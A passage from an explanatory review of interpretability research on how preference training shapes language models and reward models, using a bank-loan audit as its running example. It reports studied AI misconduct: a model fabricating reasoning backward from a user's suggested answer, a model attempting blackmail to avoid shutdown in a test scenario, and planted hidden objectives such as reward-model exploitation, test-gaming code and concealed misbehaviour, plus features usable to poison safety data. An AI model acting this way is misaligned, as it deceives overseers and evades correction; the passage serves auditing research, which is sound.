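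GPT-4o described feature 17289 as harmful actions and advice. Its weight is −0.000877, so each unit of activity lowers the reward by that amount. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801. The signs of these weights make sense, but the labels can be imprecise. One of the passages that activates the "ethical considerations" feature, which raises the reward, is just a polite closing line inviting further questions. If the feature responds partly to courtesy, the reward model is also rewarding courtesy, which the label doesn't mention.

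When SARM learns from preferences in its second stage of training, the layers below the encoder change, and nothing requires the features to keep reconstructing the activations. Zhang and colleagues label the features after this stage, so the labels describe the finished reward model, but the argument that each feature captures a single concept depends on the first stage.

To test whether they could control the rewards, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution for all other responses barely changed. This is good evidence that the feature affects the score, which the formula guarantees whenever the feature is active. It is weaker evidence that the edit was precise, because "all other responses" combined the rejected answers to safety prompts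 with responses unrelated to safety. A rise in rewards for some unsafe answers could be hard to see in the combined distribution.

Interpretability didn't seem to reduce accuracy in the largest version of SARM. With 4.3 billion parameters, it scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 72.5 for the best open model in the comparison. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model listed, so the favourable result depends on the largest version alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size, its score fell to 68.4. The learned features therefore help to predict preferences, but this doesn't show that their labels are right.

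### Finding the preference pairs that teach safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and train an autoencoder on its activations. They used reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had learned from about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. To find relevant features among 16,384, they gave each one a score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

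$h_i^+$ is the feature's total activity over the preferred responses, $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones, and $C$ a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 300 and 100 and $C$ is 100, the score is 0.4. Shi and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and kept the 32 that got the top rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

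Even the top feature is hard to interpret. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the *preferred* responses. An auditor who read only the label would expect the feature to lower the reward. Perhaps it responds to any mention of a harm, which is common in refusals.

Shi and colleagues did not edit the features. They used them to rank the preference pairs by how strongly each pair favours safe behaviour, reversed the labels of the top pairs, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels reversed were:

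| How the researchers chose the pairs to reverse | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by their features reduced safety more than the alternatives did and left chat quality intact. Reversing only 0.5% of the labels this way lowered the safety score to 83.1. Deleting the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs, instead of reversing labels, raised the score to 94.2. That gain is modest, since random deletions gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0.

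The experiment shows that the features can be used to find the data from which a reward model learns about safety, which could help a developer clean a dataset or an attacker poison one. Shi and colleagues never switched off those 32 features inside the original reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model computed its scores from them.

### Reading feedback from a trained language model

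Preference training should leave some trace of the feedback in the language model itself. Marks and colleagues call these traces *learned feedback patterns*, which are changes in the activations that come from training and help the model earn reward. To compare these patterns with the true feedback, they needed a task where they knew it exactly. They trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to complete film reviews positively. The reward was the sum of the words' ratings in a public sentiment list, where people had rated each word from −4 to +4.

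The comparison then took several steps:

1. The researchers found the five layers whose weights had changed most during training and fitted sparse autoencoders to them.
2. They put together sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful".
3. They measured how far apart the features were for "great" and "okay", and counted that distance as implied positive feedback. The distance between "awful" and "okay" counted as negative feedback.
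4. They trained a probe to predict these signed distances from the features, rescaled its predictions to the range of the reward, and compared them with the word list.

The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they were much worse at ranking the words. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest value was statistically significant. A tau of 0.09 means that about 55% of word pairs are in the right order. In one model, the probe gave "loved" a value of 2.0 and "precious" a value of −0.8, while the list has 2.9 and 2.7. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models never learned such fine distinctions. They support this with the finding that the probe was more accurate for words that the trained model wrote often.

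In two further tasks, the researchers used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or deliberately more toxic. Probes on these models classified passages as rewarded or penalised with at least 99.8% accuracy. This doesn't establish that the models had learned the feedback, because the passages were rewrites that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and for the toxic models the researchers swapped the labels. A probe that detects toxicity would do well on both tasks, even on a model that had never received feedback. Running the same probes on the models before fine-tuning would show whether the accuracy depends on the feedback, but the main results don't include this comparison.

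Marks and colleagues got somewhat better evidence from an intervention, in which they set to zero the features that GPT-4 had picked out as seemingly relevant to positive sentiment. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Those features contributed to the trained behaviour in at least one model, but most of that behaviour remained without them. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows which features accompany feedback, but not how the features work together to produce an output.

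### Does DPO remove a capability or bypass it?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at the weights more directly. They studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, whose combined output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

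The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction stored in the weights, and the number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text. When a neuron is active, its direction makes some words more likely and others less likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then collected the 128 neurons whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Many of these neurons promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting just one of their directions from the last layer reduced the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, so the directions influence what the model writes.

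They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which reduced toxicity to 0.208. The weights and the toxic directions hardly changed, but the model used those directions less often. Many tiny adjustments across the layers had shifted the neurons' inputs away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it, and they could bring the toxic output back by reactivating the neurons.

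Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect these neurons account for. Lee is also an author of this later study. The test, called activation patching, runs the original model but sets chosen neurons to the average activations that they have after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, then patching them should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity. It didn't, even with the 256 most toxic neurons:

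| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explained 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. Yang and colleagues found that DPO had slightly shifted activations throughout the network. The shifts in 52% to 58% of neurons reduced toxicity and the rest increased it, for a net reduction. The four groups in the last column contain the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity, sorted by whether their directions promote or oppose toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO.

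Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in two of the models. The larger reduction is expected because the patch leaves out the neurons that moved in the wrong direction. The four groups accurately account for where the effect comes from, but they contain over half of all the neurons in these blocks, which is too many for someone to inspect.

The later work replaces the claim that a few neurons account for the effect, but not the claim that the capability stays in the weights. If preference training treats a disliked reason like a disliked word, the bank's model from the earlier example might stop mentioning an applicant's district in its explanations while the weights that use the district remain almost the same. Neither study tested this, and toxicity is a much simpler property than a reason for a decision.

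### Tracking features through reinforcement learning

Comparing features before and after training has a practical problem. Two separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, get round this by training one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints together. Each feature then refers to the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its average activity:

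$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(\text{end}) - \bar{a}_f(\text{start})$$

Their main experiment followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. An automatic check rewarded answers that were correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a box or a pair of tags. Because the reward was not based on human preferences, the study is only indirect evidence about preference training.

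About ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. Du and colleagues then tested causation by adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations as it wrote:

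| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The intervention reproduced the effect of training, and adding random directions didn't produce the same peak. Most of the effect came from putting answers in the wrapper. Accuracy counting answers in any format changed by only a few points, well within the margin of error. The paper's abstract gives the share of the gain that the features recover as around 80%, but the figures above give 114%, so the exact share is unclear. Adding the same directions at twice the strength reduced accuracy to zero.

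Du and colleagues also removed features from the trained model. When they removed a small set that seemed to serve arithmetic, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. The arithmetic features were therefore necessary for some of the model's performance, but they weren't sufficient, because activating them in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had gained in that test. The removal tests were inconclusive in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

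Reinforcement learning also improved more than formatting. Over 2,000 further steps, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a related mathematics model, though, training turned 29 problems from wrong to right, and the original model could already solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts, so training had mostly made successful solutions more likely.

The autoencoder also leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and any change in that part doesn't appear among the features. The finding that a few formatting features changed most therefore applies only to the part that the autoencoder explains.

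### When a "good reasoning" feature tracks something simpler

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active in good solutions than in bad ones, then tested whether these features reflect reasoning. They trained the autoencoder on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning.

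When the researchers compared good and bad solutions on all 16,384 features, the two groups overlapped almost completely. Their silhouette score was 0.005 (scores are near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones). The score rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups. Much of that increase occurred because they chose features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data.

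The good and bad solutions also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning quality. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Every good solution closed its reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones, and the good solutions were typically more than twice as long. A classifier using only these three cues reached an AUC of 0.70, meaning it would rank a random good solution above a random bad one 70% of the time. An ordinary text classifier, with no access to activations, reached 0.75 on solutions outside its training data.

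These results show that superficial differences are enough to tell many good solutions from bad ones, and that the separation alone is no evidence of a reasoning feature. Nagilla and colleagues also conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the model produced a complete, well-formed solution, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. Removing digits and answer cues from the text barely affected the text classifier, so the wording must differ in other ways too. The result for the three structural cues varied widely between parts of the data. The classifiers and the silhouette score also measure different things, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of the 0.79 comes from completeness.

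A public autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups, even after the same kind of selection, which suggests that the 0.79 depends on fitting an autoencoder to this particular dataset. Nagilla and colleagues note that their results come from single runs and that they lack the most direct control, an autoencoder trained the same way on unfiltered solutions.

The same check would be useful for the other studies. If a text classifier could identify the passages in Marks and colleagues' toxicity task as well as the probes did, the probes' accuracy would be weak evidence of what the model had learned from feedback. Likewise, if an auditor finds a feature in the bank's model that is more active for approved applications, they should check whether it just tracks longer or more carefully completed forms.

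### From changed features to a single answer

A developer can use a map of changed features to see what a model has learned from a reward. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the score used in the reward more than tripled, and the features helped show that most of the gain was in presentation. Developers could find unwanted changes in a reward model or a language model the same way, before anyone thought to test for them.

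However, the map is an average. A feature's mean activity over 1,000 loan applications rises by 0.1 whether its activity rises by 0.1 in every application or by 1.0 in only 100 of them and stays the same in the rest. To explain one refusal, an auditor has to check whether the feature was active for that applicant, and then whether changing the feature changes the decision.

The cause of a refusal may also lie in something that preference training didn't change. Suppose the bank's model learned in pretraining to associate certain districts with unpaid debts, and preference training only taught it to write polite letters that cite the applicant's finances. Comparing the model before and after preference training would highlight the features behind the letters but miss the association with districts. In a real case, preference training hardly changed the toxic directions in GPT-2, which could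 still produce toxic text.

SARM comes closer to explaining individual cases, because its formula breaks down the reward for any single response exactly. But the breakdown starts from the features and does not show how the layers below computed them. It also explains only the reward, and the reward model is normally not used once the language model is deployed. Even a complete account of why a reward model favours letters that cite debt would explain how the bank's model came to write such letters, but not why it refused this applicant.

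## Tracing single decisions inside a model

To explain why the bank's model refused one applicant, a researcher has to trace the computation from the application to the refusal. One tool for this is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly one feature influenced another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

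### Building the graph

Because features seldom match single neurons, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons. It uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder reproduces how the neurons transform activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations themselves.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers calculate what it misses:

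$$\mathbf{y} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the output of the neurons in one layer, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the transcoder's approximation of it, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the error. The graph includes $\mathbf{e}$ as an *error node*, which influences later features but is itself unexplained. The researchers also copy the model's attention patterns and treat them as fixed. These patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

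With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activity multiplied by the weight of their connection. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 adds 0.6 to the next feature. Software draws the features as nodes and these contributions as edges, then removes those that matter least for the answer. The researchers label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

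The finished graph describes the substitute network, so it's only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a group of features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

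### A calculation that runs backwards

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, which gives the user's answer.

According to the graph, the model worked backward from the user's answer of 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine, although its written reasoning started with the cosine and derived the answer from it. Features for the user's "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5. Those led to a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", and then to features that make the model write an 8.

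If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation, and a reader who checked only the number might not notice anything wrong.

The interventions supported the graph. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and suppressing the features nearest the output made a number beginning with 8 less likely. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new suggestion.

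They compared this case with two others, a problem that the model could solve and the cosine problem without a suggested answer:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation using the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Cosine of 23423, no suggestion | That it had used a calculator | No calculation, apparently a guess |
| Cosine of 23423, user suggests 4 | A cosine of 0.8, then multiplication by 5 | Division of the user's 4 by 5 |

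On the square-root problem, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. A wrong suggestion from the user sometimes made the model reconsider, but it always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer. So the same model explained one calculation faithfully and made up another, apparently depending on whether it could do the calculation.

The middle row is less certain. Claude had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false, but Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. Claude might, for example, favour certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

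A planted-cue test could also have shown that the user's suggestion affected the answer. The graph additionally shows how it did so and which written step the model made up, but not why the model used the suggestion at all. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy are involved, which would connect the case to preference training. Their method can't test this because it takes the attention patterns as given, and those patterns determine whether the model draws on the user's "4". Running the same prompt on the model before and after preference training would test that connection more directly.

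These are also favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They had a clear guess about the cosine problem before they started, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. When the method works, an experienced researcher needs one or two hours to understand a graph broadly, and longer to validate that understanding. A bank could spend that time on a disputed refusal, but probably not on every application.

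### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A cheaper method looks for concepts that the model could express in words but may never write. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the matrix of derivatives that it uses:

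$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The derivative measures how a small change in them would alter the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix per layer. To read a particular set of activations, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer, rescale the result, and apply the model's output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

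For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

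The researchers tested whether any direction that encodes "spider" would have worked just as well. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original values. Most of the causal effect in these tasks therefore came from the small part that the lens can read.

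Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few lens directions the *J-space*. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information in the brain is available for conscious use, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, though the main results come from Anthropic's models.

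Most of what the model computes lies outside the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, researchers gave the model short Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. All these tasks used the language of the passage, but only some depended on its representation in the J-space, so the J-space alone can't explain all of them.

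A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. At the highest setting, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, which fits the theoretical argument that a chain of thought can serve as working memory.

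The lens could miss the influence of an applicant's district if the district affects the bank's model the way the language of a Spanish text affects the prediction of its next word. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

The lens can also provide evidence that a model's stated reason influenced its decision. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It declined in all 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced such statements to 3%, and the model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, as its written reasoning suggested. It wasn't the only cause, because the model still usually declined and gave ethical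 reasons.

In another experiment, the lens found something that the model's text left out. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. Just after the forced choice, however, the lens gave the word "BUT" a high score, much higher than in the base model or when the forced choice was the one the model preferred. Post-training evidently changed what the lens found here, but post-training includes more than preference training. Gurnee and colleagues did not report removing the "BUT" direction in this experiment, so its effect on the model's argument is unknown.

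### Removing a bias that the reasoning leaves out

Editing a model's internals can be useful even when nobody has traced the full computation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring decisions. They found that simple instructions not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested could eliminate racial and gender bias, failed once the prompts included realistic details about the job and its context. Models could also infer an applicant's demographic group from subtle cues, such as a college affiliation, and become biased with no sign of it in their chain of thought.

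Using a simple artificial dataset, the researchers found directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender. They then neutralised those directions while the model was running, with a technique called affine concept editing. In its basic form, the edit is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v} + c\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original set of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ is a constant. The second term removes whatever the activations contain along $\mathbf{v}$, and the third puts the same amount back for everyone. If men average 3 along a gender direction and women average 1, setting $c$ to 2 gives every applicant the midpoint.

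The edit reduced the measured bias to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all cases, while largely preserving the models' performance. It also worked on realistic applications that looked quite different from the dataset used to find the directions.

This is causal evidence, which the written reasoning didn't provide. If decisions become less biased when a direction no longer varies between applicants, then information along that direction was affecting the decisions. That information might not be race itself, because a direction that correlates with race could also carry information about colleges or neighbourhoods. An auditor could apply the same edit in one refused applicant's case and see whether the decision changes. A change would show that the direction affected this decision, but not how the model combined it with the applicant's qualifications. The auditor would also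 have to suspect race or gender in advance, because the method starts with a named attribute.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows all the real reasons behind an ordinary model's decisions, so it's hard to tell how much a method for examining its internals misses. Some researchers therefore plant an objective in a model and ask others to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (not the Marks and colleagues who studied learned feedback patterns).

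The researchers trained a model on fictional documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit other biases from the documents without having been rewarded for doing so, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, which makes it an extreme version of what preference training might produce by accident.

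Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. Because all three also had the data, their success doesn't show how much interpretability helped. A cleaner comparison would give two teams the same prompts and data but let only one access the activations.

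Lindsey and colleagues later drew attribution graphs for this model, already knowing its objective. They found a feature that represented the reward-model biases and was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one case. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant role.

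In one example, a user asked about top law schools. After listing some, the model would often add a reminder to call the emergency services if the user witnessed a crime, or to vote. Among 50 continuations, 42% had the emergency services reminder and 56% had the voting reminder. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. A reader would probably see odd but well-meant advice, whereas the graph and the intervention connect it to what the model had learned about reward models.

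In a second example, the user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and ordinary recipe features promoted it more. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that rewarding the chocolate habit directly had built a shortcut that no longer needed the general objective. But suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so pleasing the reward model and a habit of recommending chocolate each explain only part of the model's answer.

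Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on this model. "Reward" and "bias" were consistently among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of its replies, even to a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to the middle layers, found neither word. The researchers knew which words to count, so the result shows that the information was readable, but not that an auditor who didn't know them would have picked them out from more ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

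The model's outputs also contain traces of the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, to find what the model learned from fine-tuning. On this model, it found "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which correspond to two of the 52 biases, and "AI", which fits their common theme. The method doesn't require labelled features, but the fictional documents may have made the task easier because they described the biases in words.

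In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model so that others could test their methods on it. But a single model is a narrow basis for comparing methods, and human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer.

### A benchmark with 56 planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of several versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The behaviours included flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

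An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 played the auditor. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each model and tool, Sheshadri and colleagues could measure what each tool added to ordinary conversation:

| Additional tool | Needs access to activations | Success rate |
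|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the *user's* next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the activations. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the model often admitted to misbehaviour it didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

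The five tools that needed the activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same training against confessing but had learned from conversations.

The stronger training against confessing used a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, with confessions as the bad examples. On models trained this way, tools that used the activations did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than conversation alone. The training resembles the blind-judge argument, in which a model penalised for admissions learns to leave them out. But the researchers penalised confessions on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary raters have the same effect.

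Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall on any type of model. Their one clear success was on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. Forcing the first words of a reply with a helper model worked better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

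Part of the problem was the auditing agent, and a better investigator might make more of the same evidence. For the models that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they planted each behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer internal traces than ordinary training does. Prompting isn't always enough, since in an earlier game auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

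AuditBench measures whether an auditor can find a general tendency, which is a different task from explaining one answer. An auditor might correctly conclude that a model defers to users and still not know whether deference caused a particular reply.

### What an internal explanation can miss

Reconstruction error can hide the decisive step. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write malware when the request was deliberately garbled, and almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The graph contained features for refusing, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them. The transcoder had presumably learned too little about this kind of text, and an auditor can expect the same difficulty with unusual loan applications.

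Attention causes a different gap in the graph's explanation. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter B in the question. That is true but useless, because it doesn't explain why the model drew on that option and not the others. The bank's model might similarly choose between "approve" and "refuse" by drawing on one part of an application, and the graph would show which part but not why.

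More than one internal account can also fit the same behaviour. A transcoder learns to match each layer's output, but it may do so by a different mechanism from the model's. One layer after a change to the features, the effects in the substitute and the real model were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that some indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the model. The J-lens has a similar problem because it has more directions than the activations have dimensions, so many different combinations can add up to the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues choose a combination with few directions, which is easier to read but may not be the one the model uses.

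In the bank's case, if applicants from poor districts nearly always have heavy debts, a circuit from debts to refusal would produce almost the same decisions as a circuit from district to refusal. Suppressing each circuit in turn could show which one the model uses. But if the model has both and either is enough to cause a refusal, suppressing one leaves the decision unchanged. Tests that change one factor in the application at a time fail for the same reason.

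A probe avoids some of this complexity, but it can't show whether the model uses the information it detects. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with Spanish passages shows a similar limit, although they read the activations with the lens instead of a trained probe. "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task, but swapping it affected only the tasks that asked about the language or required reasoning from it. An auditor couldn't have seen this difference from the readout alone.

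Sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on probes by finding the important concepts without labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on autoencoder features and compared them with simple baselines, including under conditions that should favour the autoencoders, such as scarce data and noisy labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. This counts against using them to detect a property that the auditor can already name and label. It is less relevant to their use for suggesting properties that nobody had thought of, although AuditBench tested that use and its results were also mostly discouraging.

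### Why finding nothing proves little

A researcher may fail to find a feature for a concept because the model spreads it over many features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. The bank's model might likewise have separate features for dozens of neighbourhoods and none for "poor district". The J-lens also has trouble with concepts that lack a one-token name, such as "poor district".

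A standard attribution graph shows only active features, so it may also omit part of the explanation when a relevant feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are active by default but which familiar names suppress. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper by other people, partly because these features were inactive.

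How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method would have found a problem. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a hidden factor exists, and $s$ the chance that the method would detect it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

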